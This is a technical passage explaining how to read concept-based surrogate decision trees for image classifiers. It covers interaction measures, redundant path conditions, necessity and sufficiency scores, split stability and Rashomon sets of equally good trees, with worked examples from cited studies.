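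The next step is to repeat the calculation on the network's outputs without the tree. Grouping the photographs by the two concepts gives shares of 1.00 (15 of 15), 0.92 (23 of 25), 0 (0 of 45) and 0.80 (12 of 15). The contrast is 1.00 − 0.92 − 0 + 0.80 = 0.88, which differs from the tree's contrast of 0.80 because the tree merged two of the groups. Both contrasts are calculated from labels. If the network is the one that adds 3 and subtracts 2, the same calculation on its totals gives 2 − 4 − (−1) + 1 = 0, so the totals show no interaction.

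Small groups make the result uncertain. If logits vary within each group with a standard deviation of 1.5, the contrast from these hundred photographs has a margin of error of about 1.3. The four groups also differ in more than wheels and grass. Most of the photographs with grass and no wheel show a dog, so fur could account for part of the contrast.

To avoid this, we need four versions of the same input. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, do this by masking parts of an input, for example replacing them with average values. For a set S of parts, they compute

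I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where v(T) is the network's output, usually the log-odds of the correct class, when only the parts in T are visible, and |S| is the number of parts in S. For two parts a and b, this is v(a,b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing), the interaction contrast. For larger sets, it measures what the whole combination adds beyond all the smaller ones. They call each such combination a concept, though it is a set of input parts and may not correspond to anything a person would name.

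They applied this to networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. The parts of the shapes had names, such as a motorbike's front wheel, light and frame. Only about 20 to 80 combinations per input had an effect larger than 5% of the strongest effect. The combination of a motorbike's light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples they show.

However, Li and Zhang mask everything outside the set, so their contrast for a wheel and a light comes from inputs in which the rest of the motorbike is missing. A network may respond oddly to such inputs. To learn whether two concepts a and b interact in ordinary photographs, it seems better to leave the rest of the image visible and compute v(all) − v(all but a) − v(all but b) + v(all but a and b).

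### Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic

The contrast applies to two yes/no concepts. A more general measure comes from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) and also works for graded scores. It uses partial dependence, which is the average output when we set one or more variables to chosen values in every row and leave the rest of each row unchanged. Let F_j be the partial dependence on variable j alone and F_jk that on j and k together, each shifted so that its average is zero. Then

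H²_jk = Σ [F_jk(x_j, x_k) − F_j(x_j) − F_k(x_k)]² / Σ F_jk(x_j, x_k)²

where both sums run over the data. The numerator measures what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects, so H² is the share of the joint effect's variance that an additive model cannot capture. For the three functions in the first table, it is 0 for 2A + B, 1/3 for "A and B", and 1 for "exactly one of A, B". Like the contrast, it depends on the scale. For the logit 4A + 4B − 6, it is 0 on the logits, 0.21 on the probabilities and 0.33 on the labels.

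A related version of the statistic compares one variable with all the others at once, which narrows the search, and another tests for interactions among three variables. Friedman and Popescu tried these statistics on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 variables, only eight of which affected the outcome. The statistics correctly identified a three-way interaction among the first three variables and a two-way interaction between the next two, and showed no interactions for the variables with purely additive effects.

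H² measures an interaction relative to the pair's joint effect, so it can be large when that effect is negligible. If chance differences give a pair of irrelevant concepts the centred outputs 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, H² is 1, three times the value for "A and B". *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports such a failure with a boosted model, where H² missed the one pair that really interacted and was highest for two pairs of variables that had no effect on the outcome. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the model's whole output instead, which gives negligible interactions small values.

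Correlated variables are another problem because partial dependence averages over combinations of their values that rarely or never occur. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that this can inflate H. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1, that estimates from a subsample can be unstable, and that there are no agreed thresholds for a strong or weak interaction.

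Friedman and Popescu offer a way to judge the value of H without a fixed threshold. They fit a model with no interactions to the outputs, shuffle its errors among the inputs, and add them back to its predictions. This gives artificial outputs with purely additive effects and realistic noise. They then fit the full model to these outputs, compute H, and repeat the process. If the original H is no higher than these values, the apparent interaction may be due to chance. Refitting a large model many times would take a lot of compute, but a surrogate tree takes only seconds to grow. The same procedure works for the interaction contrast, where it shows how large a contrast the tree would produce if the concepts' effects on the logits were purely additive.

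The H-statistic needs only a model's outputs at chosen inputs, so it works for any black box. But an image network takes images as inputs, not concept values, so H computed over concept columns describes only the surrogate. We still have to check whether the network has any interaction we find this way.

### Concepts that recur together on paths

Another approach is to grow many trees and count which variables keep occurring together on the same paths. A well-known version is Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*. Their method has three steps:

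- Grow a random forest and compute each variable's impurity decrease. Then grow another in which variables with a higher impurity decrease are more likely to be available at each split, and repeat a few times.
- For each input, list the variables on its path through each tree. Take the lists for several randomly chosen inputs of the same class and keep only the variables common to all of them. A combination that survives this many times over is a candidate interaction.
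- Repeat the search on 10 to 30 random resamples of the data. A combination's stability score is the share of resamples in which it appears.

Basu and colleagues used the method to predict which of 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA switch genes on in the embryo. It found 20 pairs of regulatory proteins with a stability score above 0.5, and earlier research had reported 16 of them as interacting. This is encouraging, but biologists have studied these proteins for decades, so the result would be easier to judge alongside the share of randomly chosen pairs that are also known to interact.

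In simulations, the outcome depended on four of 50 variables through "and", "or" or an XOR-like rule, and 20% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary forest never recovered the full combination of four. Given enough data, the method always ranked it as the most stable combination of four after four or five rounds of reweighting. For the XOR-like rule, the researchers chose a threshold at which some of the variables also had individual effects, which the reweighting needed to get started.

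The method failed in other settings. When some outcomes followed one rule and the rest followed another, it tended to find only the dominant rule. With correlations of 0.75 within blocks of variables, it returned many more false combinations, with irrelevant variables replacing relevant ones. Basu and colleagues also state that the method does not distinguish additive from non-additive combinations. This matters for concept trees because A and B share a path even when the output is the additive function 2A + B. A high stability score therefore shows that two concepts reliably appear together on the forest's paths, but not that their contrast differs from zero.

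The direction of each split can help distinguish an interaction from an additive effect. A tree fit to "A and B" splits on B where A is present, but splitting on B where A is absent would not improve the fit. A tree fit to 2A + B splits on B in both cases. Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*. They count how often a set of variables, each with a direction, occurs together on paths, giving more weight to shorter paths. This weighted count has a maximum that depends only on the size of the set. With enough data, a set reaches the maximum if and only if it consists of one or more complete interactions, where a variable that acts alone also counts as a complete interaction.

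A set that reaches the maximum may therefore combine separate effects. If the output depends on A and, separately, on "B and C", then A, B and C together reach the maximum, even though A does not interact with B or C. The smaller sets show this, because A alone reaches the maximum and so do B and C together, but B alone does not.

The theorem requires independent variables and an output that is a sum of "and" rules, no two of which share a variable. If rules share variables, more than one set of rules may produce the same output. For example, "both or neither of A and B" can be written as the sum of two rules, A with B and not-A with not-B, or as 1 minus two other rules, A with not-B and not-A with B. It is therefore impossible to determine from the outputs which rules are the real ones.

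Each split must also use a variable from a random subset whose size is a fixed share of the total. The splits hardly depend on the outputs if the subset is too small, and all the trees are nearly the same if it is too large. CART considers every concept at every split when it builds a single surrogate tree, so the guarantee does not apply to recurrence on that tree's paths. Concepts in photographs are seldom independent either, although simulations by Behr and colleagues suggest that weak correlations do little harm.

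### Leaving the splits to carry interactions

Interactions are hard to read from an ordinary tree because each leaf holds a single value, so the tree needs splits to represent every effect, whether or not the concepts interact. A model-based tree instead has a small model in each leaf. If this model is linear, with a separate effect for each concept, the tree can represent the function 2A + B without any splits and has to split only where the effects change.

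A tree with linear models in its leaves can represent "A and B" with one split on A, using the model B where A is true and 0 where A is false. The same split can represent "exactly one of A, B", with 1 − B where A is true and B where A is false. An algorithm that judges a split by how well linear models fit afterwards will find this split immediately, because the error falls to zero. Such a tree therefore avoids the greedy failure for a pair of concepts.

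Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four ways of growing these trees as surrogates:

- SLIM tries every possible split, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest error.
- MOB fits one linear model to the node and sorts the inputs by each variable in turn. It splits on the variable along which the model's coefficients seem to change most, and then tries every split point.
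- CTree also looks for changing coefficients, but it uses a test that is better at detecting gradual changes, whereas MOB's is better at abrupt ones. It chooses the split point with a statistical test too.
- GUIDE checks whether the model's errors tend to be positive or negative for particular values of a variable, or for particular combinations of two variables.

The surrogates approximated either a regression model or XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. Herbinger and colleagues specified which variables interact in both kinds of model. They grew each tree on 1,000 inputs, tested it on 500, limited its depth to 6, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They measured fidelity by R², size by the number of leaves, and stability mainly by the Rand index, which is the share of input pairs that two trees both put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves.

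In the "smooth" scenario, the outcome was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, with every variable spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect of x₂ increases gradually with x₃, so no single split can capture it. Ignoring the noise, the interaction accounts for 15% of the variance, so one linear model reaches an R² of 0.85. Dividing the range of x₃ into k equal parts, with a linear model in each, leaves 0.15/k² of the variance unexplained. Two leaves should therefore reach about 0.963, which is almost exactly what Herbinger and colleagues found for the smallest trees, and sixteen should reach 0.999. The sixteen-leaf tree would look complicated to a reader, even though the interaction in the formula is a single product.

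In the "subgroup" scenario, x₂ had a different linear effect in each of four groups, defined by a yes/no variable x₃ and by whether x₁ was above its average. As surrogates for XGBoost, SLIM and GUIDE found exactly these four groups in every run with the settings compared. MOB and CTree mostly split on x₂ instead, which took many more leaves and gave lower fidelity. In the table below, the smooth columns are for surrogates of XGBoost. The subgroup columns are for trees fitted directly to the simulated data and come from Loibl (2023), *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, the master's thesis behind the paper.

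| Algorithm | Smooth: mean leaves (range) | Smooth: test R² | Subgroups: mean leaves | Subgroups: test R² | Subgroups: share of splitting on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 (8–17) | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.988 | 0% |
| GUIDE | 14.2 (8–17) | 0.991 | 4.0 | 0.988 | 0% |
| MOB | 12.9 (11–15) | 0.991 | 14.9 | 0.965 | 87% |
| CTree | 14.1 (11–17) | 0.990 | 13.6 | 0.941 | 99% |

Splitting on x₂ is reasonable, since x₂ takes part in the interactions. But a split in a model-based tree shows only that a variable is involved. To find which variables it interacts with, the reader has to check which coefficients differ between the two sides of the split.

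A third scenario combined smooth and subgroup interactions. SLIM and GUIDE again had slightly higher fidelity for the same number of leaves, because they used the yes/no variables more often. MOB and CTree divided the inputs more consistently from run to run. In the smooth scenario, they were also more stable when the trees copying XGBoost were small, and their number of leaves depended much less on the stopping rule. Changing SLIM's required improvement from 15% to 5% raised its average from 2.3 leaves to 14.3, while relaxing MOB's significance level from 0.001 to 0.05 raised its average only from 10.9 to 12.9.

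Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE when the interactions are likely to involve subgroups, and MOB or CTree when they are likely to be smooth. For smooth interactions, they also suggest considering a single additive model with a few pairwise terms, since a tree may need too many leaves to be readable. They recommend MOB if there is a good reason to use some variables only for splitting and others only in the leaf models.

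The subgroup scenario is the closer match for yes/no concepts, which favours SLIM or GUIDE, although the study did not test tables with only yes/no columns. Such columns also remove one source of misleading splits. A tree with linear leaf models splits on a variable with a curved effect even if nothing interacts, but a yes/no concept has only two values, so its effect cannot be curved. Mixing yes/no columns with graded scores brings back the bias towards columns with many cut points. In Loibl's tests with outcomes unrelated to any variable, SLIM almost never chose the yes/no column. MOB, CTree and GUIDE also favoured some types of column when variables could appear in both the splits and the leaf models, although these methods are supposed to avoid this bias.

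The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes additive and decision-tree surrogates over concept detectors. A model-based tree would combine the two, but a long concept list makes this difficult. With 200 concepts, each leaf model has 201 coefficients, about four times the minimum of 50 inputs per node that Herbinger and colleagues required. SLIM can handle this with a lasso penalty, which sets most coefficients to zero, but correlated concepts then displace one another from the leaf models, as they do from the splits of an ordinary tree.

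## Reading a path from root to leaf

To explain a single output, people usually read the input's path through the tree as a rule. If a photograph labelled "soccer field" ends at a leaf below "grass", "goalpost" and "no ice", the path reads as one compound concept, a grassy place with goalposts and no ice. The network may not need all three conditions to give that label, because a path includes every split between the root and the leaf, and some of those splits may only have separated off other inputs.

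### Conditions the tree does not need

Suppose a network outputs 1 whenever concept A or concept B is present. A is present in 50% of the inputs and B in 40%, independently. CART splits on A first, and every input with A goes to a leaf with the output 1. It then splits the remaining inputs on B, so the path to the other leaf with the output 1 is "not A, and B". B is enough on its own, and "not A" is on the path only because the split at the root already removed the inputs with A. The path therefore covers only 20% of the inputs, although B is present in 40% and guarantees the output for all of them. A reader who overlooks this could wrongly conclude that B works only when A is absent, or even that A counts against the output.

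*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses the same function to introduce explanation-redundant paths. A path is explanation-redundant if some of its conditions alone guarantee the tree's label, whatever the values of the other concepts.

The tree of cars and dogs also has a path with a redundant condition. On the path "no wheel, no grass", which leads to "car", the condition "no wheel" is unnecessary because the tree labels every photograph without grass "car". On the path "no wheel, grass", which leads to "dog", both conditions are needed because the tree labels a photograph "car" if it has both a wheel and grass, or neither. Likewise, whether "without wheel" matters on Chyung and colleagues' path from "eyebrow" to "person" depends on how their tree labels photographs that show both an eyebrow and a wheel.

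### Removing conditions one at a time

To shorten a path, Izza and colleagues drop one condition and check whether an input that meets the remaining ones could now reach a leaf with a different label. If it could, they restore the condition. If not, they leave it out and try the next.

Their second example is the function "(A and B) or (C and D)". One path in its tree is "A, not B, C, D", which ends at a leaf with the output 1. An input that follows this path can't reach any of the four leaves with the output 0, because the path to each of them contradicts at least one of these conditions.

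| Path to a leaf with output 0 | Conditions it contradicts |
|---|---|
| not A, not C | A, C |
| not A, C, not D | A, D |
| A, not B, not C | C |
| A, not B, C, not D | D |

We can drop A because every row still has a condition that blocks it. We can drop "not B" for the same reason. C and D must stay, because without C nothing would block the third leaf, and without D nothing would block the fourth. This shortens the path from four conditions to "C and D", which is what the function requires.

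Checking whether a condition can be removed is fast because each check only requires going through the tree. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that removing redundant conditions from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for one tree-growing program and 0.29 seconds for another. The result is irreducible, meaning that no further condition can be removed, but it may not be the shortest possible, and removing conditions in a different order can give a different result. One path with ten conditions had 39 irreducible versions of two to four conditions each. A reader who sees only one of them could wrongly conclude that the omitted concepts play no part.

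Even the smallest tree that is correct on all inputs can have a path with unnecessary conditions, so a better search for the tree would not solve the problem. Izza and colleagues prove this with the function "at least one of m concepts is present", for which every correct tree has such a path. Whichever concept the tree splits on first, inputs that have it go to a leaf with output 1. For the other inputs, the tree must compute the same function of the remaining m − 1 concepts. The last path to output 1 therefore contains m − 1 absences and one presence, although the presence alone is enough for that output.

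They also found redundancy in most of the trees they examined. On dozens of public data sets, an average of 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees grown by one program, which they limited to depth 6, and 46.9% in trees grown by the other. All 24 example trees they took from textbooks and papers had at least one redundant path, and in the first example from the 1984 book on CART, two of the four paths were redundant. For one standard test problem, CART grew a tree with 16 paths, of which 62% were redundant. A program that searches for the best small tree produced one with only nine paths, but 55% of those were redundant.

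These trees predicted true labels from ordinary variables, but redundancy depends only on the tree, so the method works equally well on a surrogate. Concept trees may be especially prone to redundancy because most concepts are absent from most images, so a typical path probably tests several absent concepts before reaching one that is present.

A shortened path guarantees only the tree's label, and the network may give a different one. The tree labels all 40 photographs without grass "car", but the network gives that label to only 35 of them. The reader therefore needs the fidelity for all the inputs that the shorter rule covers (here 87.5%), which can differ from the fidelity at the original leaf (here 80%).

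The check also allows every combination of concept values, including ones that never occur. Suppose the tree would label a photograph "ice rink" if it contained grass, a goalpost and ice. The check then keeps "no ice" on the path to "soccer field", even if no photograph contains all three. Izza and colleagues' version of the method accepts rules about which combinations are possible. For example, given the rule that a hubcap always comes with a wheel, it would shorten "wheel, hubcap" to "hubcap".

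### Necessary and sufficient concepts

In the "A or B" example, B is sufficient for the output 1 but not necessary, since A would do as well. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, measure such relations directly, one concept and one class at a time. They distinguish four:

| Relation | Meaning | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | if the class, then the concept | class without concept |
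| Sufficient | if the concept, then the class | concept without class |
| Negative necessary | if the class, then not the concept | class and concept together |
| Negative sufficient | if not the concept, then the class | neither |

These relations would correctly show that each concept is sufficient for "A or B". But no single concept is necessary or sufficient for "(A and B) or (C and D)", so only a method that combines concepts, such as a tree, can describe that function.

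Their concept detectors are more flexible than linear ones. They cut the network in two at an inner layer and leave the first part unchanged. They copy the second part with its weights, adjust its number of outputs, and retrain the copy to detect the concept. They begin with the last layer and work backwards until a detector is accurate enough.

The argument for this design is that the later layers can use a concept only if layers with the same structure can extract it. If the retrained copy fails to find the concept, the network has presumably lost it by that layer. Finding the concept is weaker evidence that the layer contains it, because a flexible detector may compute the concept itself, especially when the cut is early and most of the network is retrained. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili recognise that a layer can contain a concept that the network does not use, and they rely on the four scores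 to detect this.

### How the score works

To compute the scores, they run the network and the detector on a query set without labels. Each image then has a class output and a concept output between 0 and 1. For the "necessary" relation and a threshold t, an image counts as having the class if its class output is at least t, and the concept if its concept output is at least 1 − t. Let

P = share of images with the class that also have the concept

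R = share of images without the concept that also lack the class

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P and R are both 1 if there are no counterexamples. The score is the area under the curve of F1 against t, for t from 0 to 1. The other three relations use the same calculation after swapping the class and the concept, or replacing an output with one minus its value.

If the two outputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then P and R both equal t. F1 is therefore also t, and the area is 0.5. It would be natural to treat 0.5 as the score of an unrelated concept, but trained classifiers often give outputs close to 0 or 1. In that case F1 is nearly the same at every threshold. For an unrelated class and concept that are present in shares p and q of the images, the "necessary" score is then about

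2q(1 − p) / (q + 1 − p)

If a class appears in 10% of images and an unrelated concept appears in 90%, the score is 0.9. A high score can therefore result simply from the class being rare and the concept being common.

This changes how we should read the main results. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs with the correct word written across them. The caption "dog" had a "necessary" score of 0.98 for the class "dog". For a second network, trained on photographs with random captions, all four scores were low.

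In the other experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that each of the ten digits had its own pair of colours. The colours of the digit 1 had a "necessary" score of 0.86 for the class "1" and a "negative necessary" score of 0.93 for the class "0". The last column below gives the score an unrelated but equally common concept would get, assuming the classes are equally frequent and the outputs are close to 0 or 1.

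| Concept and class | Relation | Score | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption "dog", class "dog" | Necessary | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Colours of 1, class "1" | Necessary | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Colours of 1, class "0" | Negative necessary | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The first two scores are far above chance. The third is the second highest but provides almost no evidence, because two unrelated properties that each appear in a tenth of the images rarely coincide anyway. Anyone who uses these scores should compute the score expected by chance for each pair, for example by shuffling the concept outputs among the images.

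### Whether the relations are causal

The scores only measure how often two classifiers' outputs coincide on a set of images, although Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe the relations as causal. If the caption "dog" appeared on exactly the photographs that show dogs, it would get a "necessary" score close to 1 even for a network that recognised dogs by their faces alone.

In statistics, the probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would have been different without the suspected cause, among cases where both occurred. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) notes that observational data cannot determine this probability without the further assumption that the cause can change the outcome in only one direction.

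We can rerun a network on a changed input, and *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions from time series, uses this to define necessity and sufficiency. A set of segments is necessary and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the model receives only those segments and changes when it receives only the rest. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) extends the idea to regions of inputs, which is closer to a path, since a path also picks out a region. It looks for an input region and an output region such that, with high probability, an input being in the first is both necessary and sufficient for its output being in the second.

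In a test that comes close to an intervention, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili gave the caption network photographs of each animal with each caption, so that the animal no longer determined the caption. The caption "cat" still had a "negative necessary" score very close to 1 for the class "dog". This is much better evidence that the network responds to the caption, because a network that recognised only the animals would often have output "dog" for a dog captioned "cat".

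They used the same photographs to test a common alternative. This method estimates a concept's influence from how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. The estimated influence of "cat" on "dog" was positive for every image, the opposite of what they had planted. The four scores could also miss a planted relation when computed with linear detectors. At an early layer of the caption network, all four scores were almost the same with linear detectors but clearly different with the retrained copies.

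### Scenes, sheep and dirt fields

The next experiment used a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and a query set of 10,000 images. For each scene, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili listed the seven concepts with the highest "necessary" scores and compared them with the seven from an earlier method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which splits a class's weights into concept directions. For "soccer field", their list was grass, pitch, grandstand, court, person, post and goal. The IBD list included cage, ice rink, tennis court and telephone booth.

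Three people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to each scene, and the new lists contained fewer concepts that a majority had marked. This shows that the lists are plausible, but not that they describe the network, which may well rely on something people consider irrelevant. The score also favours concepts that are common across all classes. With 365 equally frequent classes, an unrelated concept present in half of the images would score about 0.67, and one present in 5% would score about 0.10.

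For a fair comparison, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili reused the linear detectors from IBD. They then ranked the query images by each detector's output. The top images for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" showed dirt fields, such as a horse race track, and some ranked highly for more than one animal. They suggest that the layer has merged the animals into a general "animal" concept because the species does not matter for recognising scenes. The dirt fields make it seem at least as likely that the detectors learned the ground on which these animals usually stand.

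A bad concept detector can make a path misleading even after we remove every redundant condition. For example, if the "elephant" detector responds to dirt fields, a "no elephant" condition may be excluding dirt fields instead of elephants. IBD ranked "elephant" as the fifth most important concept for the scene "raft", and a reader couldn't tell from that list that the detector might be bad. Looking at the images with the detector's highest and lowest outputs takes a few minutes per concept and is worth doing for every concept on a path that someone intends to rely on.

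### The trees for zen gardens and knees

In an extended version of the paper, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili grew surrogate trees over the detectors' outputs. One tree covers a single scene, "zen garden". They read its paths as the combinations of concepts that lead to this label, and they identified certain concepts whose presence can prevent it. They also grew one tree for all the scenes, but it was too large to print.

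The other published tree is for a ResNet-18 that grades osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4. The study used 16,249 X-ray images for which experts had recorded the grade and various visible signs of disease, which served as the concepts. It converted the detectors' outputs to yes or no, stopped splitting a node when it had fewer than two images per class, and merged leaves with the same label. Merging can remove a useless split at the bottom of a path, but it would not remove "not A" from the path "not A, and B". Because the minimum is so low, some paths may also depend on only a handful of images.

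Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili point out that how faithfully a tree represents the network depends on the accuracy of both the tree and the detectors, but the main text doesn't report the fidelity of any tree. For "zen garden", even high overall fidelity would be weak evidence that the tree represents the network. If the network uses its 365 labels about equally often, a tree with a single leaf that always predicts "not a zen garden" would agree with it on 99.7% of images.

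In the knee tree, the branches where a sign of disease is present usually lead to higher grades. This may be consistent with how experts grade knees, as the researchers believe, but almost any network that grades knees reasonably well would give a similar tree, because the signs and the grades both reflect how damaged a knee is.

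## Checking whether another equally good tree would say something else

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili published one tree for their knee network. CART might have put another sign of disease at the root if it had been given a different set of X-rays. Even for the same X-rays, other trees may copy the network just as well, and CART returns only one of them. More queries (inputs on which we run the network) will bring trees into agreement if they differ because each comes from a limited sample, but will not help if several trees fit equally well.

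### Why a near-tie at the root matters

If two concepts lower impurity almost equally, changing a few images can change which one CART puts at the root. The root determines which images reach each node below it, so a different root changes the images CART uses to choose every later split. The lower splits also rest on fewer images, so they change more easily. A small change in the data can therefore produce a tree that looks very different.

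We can calculate how often the better concept wins. Suppose that a split on "wheel" would lower impurity by 0.01 more than a split on "windscreen" if we had unlimited photographs, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 per photograph. Over n photographs, the standard deviation of the measured difference is 0.3/√n, so "wheel" wins with probability

Φ(0.01 × √n / 0.3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The last column repeats the calculation for a difference of 0.001.

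| Queries | Better concept wins, difference 0.01 | Better concept wins, difference 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 54% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries. For a surrogate tree, the network can label more inputs, whereas someone growing a tree from patients' true diagnoses usually cannot get that many patients.

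### How many queries a split needs

In practice we know only the measured difference, which is itself uncertain. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, therefore estimate how likely it is that a second, independent sample of the same size would lead to a different split. Both samples vary, so the variance of the gap between their results is 2σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation per query. If the measured difference is d, the estimated probability of a different choice is

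p = 1 − Φ(d√n / (σ√2))

With d = 0.01, σ = 0.3 and 1,000 queries, p is 23%. To bring it down to a chosen level α, we need about

n = 2z²σ²/d²

queries, where z is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5%, z is 1.645 and n is about 4,900. The first estimate of d may be poor, so the method adds queries, tests again, and continues until p is low enough.

A split usually has many rivals, so Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add up the probabilities that each one would beat it, which gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them would. With 200 concepts, if all 199 rivals were 0.01 behind, the number of queries needed would rise to about 22,000. Most rivals are much further behind than that, and the method drops them early. It also needs a cap on the number of queries, because two equally good splits would otherwise keep it running forever. At the cap, it chooses whichever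 split is ahead.

They tried the method on eight data sets, each time copying a random forest of 200 trees. For each forest, they used the test to grow 100 surrogates of depth 5, allowing up to 500,000 queries per split and setting α at 10%. They grew another 100 from a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data. Two trees counted as the same only if they had the same variables and cut points throughout.

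| Data set | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, with the test | Most common tree, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Heart-rate recordings | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

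With the fixed sample, almost every run gave a different tree, although the forest never changed. The test helped a lot on some data sets and much less on others, presumably because some splits were too close to separate even with 500,000 queries. Requiring identical trees is also a strict standard. A full tree of depth 5 has 31 splits, so if each were 95% reliable and independent of the others, the whole tree would recur only about 20% of the time. Trees over yes/no concepts should recur somewhat more often, since they have no cut points to vary.

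The instability did not show in fidelity, as the trees from the fixed sample matched the forests about as well as the trees grown with the test did. The longer journal version of *Approximation trees*, published in 2024, reports that fidelity did not change as the cap on queries varied. It also repeats the breast cancer experiment with a neural network that had one hidden layer of five units, and a higher cap again gave fewer different trees. The trees from a fixed sample were slightly more stable for the network than for the forest, which the paper attributes to the network's outputs being close to 0 or 1 on this easy task.

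The method is harder to apply to image networks. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker created new patient records by adding small random changes to real ones, but a concept tree needs actual photographs. Getting 500,000 photographs to a node at depth 4 takes about 8 million if every split divides them evenly. It is more realistic to confirm the first two or three levels and treat the rest of the tree as provisional.

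The test also holds the network fixed. Retraining the network on slightly different data might lead to a different tree, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker leave that for future work. This matters if we want to conclude that networks trained for this task generally rely on wheels, but not if we only want to explain one particular network.

### Trees that copy the network equally well

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extends the test from single splits to whole models, including trees and rule lists. The method fits many candidates, groups those that use the same variables in the same places, and adds queries until a new sample would be unlikely to favour a different group. One example is a random forest that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. With 1,000 queries, at least 64 of 100 trees had "irregular shape" at the root and at least 27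 had "circumscribed margin". With up to 100,000 queries, all 100 trees were the same, with "irregular shape" at the root.

The extra queries did not show which feature matters more. The most common tree with shape at the root splits on margin in both branches, and the most common tree with margin at the root splits on shape in both branches. For each of the four combinations of shape and margin, the two trees then split on the same third feature. They therefore divide the patients into the same eight groups and can give the same output for every patient. The extra queries presumably settled only which root CART's greedy rule prefers.

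For the hundred photographs of cars and dogs, CART puts "wheel" at the root, and more photographs of the same kind would make that choice more certain. But we could also put "grass" at the root, label every photograph without grass "car", and split the others on "wheel". This tree gives every photograph the same label as CART's tree, so it has the same fidelity. First-split depth ranks "wheel" and "grass" in opposite orders in the two trees, as it did for the concepts in the two exact trees for "A and B".

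To know how much a reading depends on which tree CART chose, we would like to see every tree that does about as well. Statisticians call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm, TreeFARMS, that finds all such trees for data with yes/no variables. Like CART's pruning, it scores each tree by its share of errors (for a surrogate, disagreements with the network) plus a penalty λ for each leaf. It returns every tree whose score, called the objective, is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible.

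In the cars and dogs example, let λ be 0.01. The tree with "wheel" at the root has five errors in 100 and three leaves, so its objective is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The tree with "grass" at the root also scores 0.08, and no tree does better. With ε = 10%, the limit is 0.088 and the set contains just these two trees. With ε = 15%, the limit is 0.092 and the set also includes two four-leaf trees, one with each root, that split both sides on the other concept. In both cases, half the trees in the set have "wheel" at the root and half have "grass".

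Real sets are far larger. On data about criminal reoffending, with λ = 0.005 and ε = 15%, the set contained about a trillion trees. TreeFARMS can handle sets this large because it discards whole families of trees at once. If the errors in a partial tree's finished leaves, plus the penalty for its leaves, already exceed the limit, no completed version of that tree can be in the set. The limit that images with identical concept values place on fidelity also helps to rule trees out. The algorithm then stores trees with the same objective value together instead of one by one.

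Refitting on different samples is a poor substitute for this search. Xin and colleagues grew trees on many subsets of the data with CART, random forests and an optimal-tree program, and sampled trees with a Bayesian method. On one data set, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees, while each of the other methods found about 20,000 different trees or fewer, most of which were not near-optimal. So even if a hundred refits agree, many equally good trees may still disagree with them.

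### Importance across the whole set

Once we have the set, we can compute a concept's importance in every tree and report the minimum and maximum. A concept with a high minimum matters in every good tree, and one with a low maximum matters in none. In Xin and colleagues' data on whether people would accept a bar coupon, two variables for how often they went to bars were the most important in all the good trees. On the reoffending data, variables for the number of prior offences were very important in some of the good trees.

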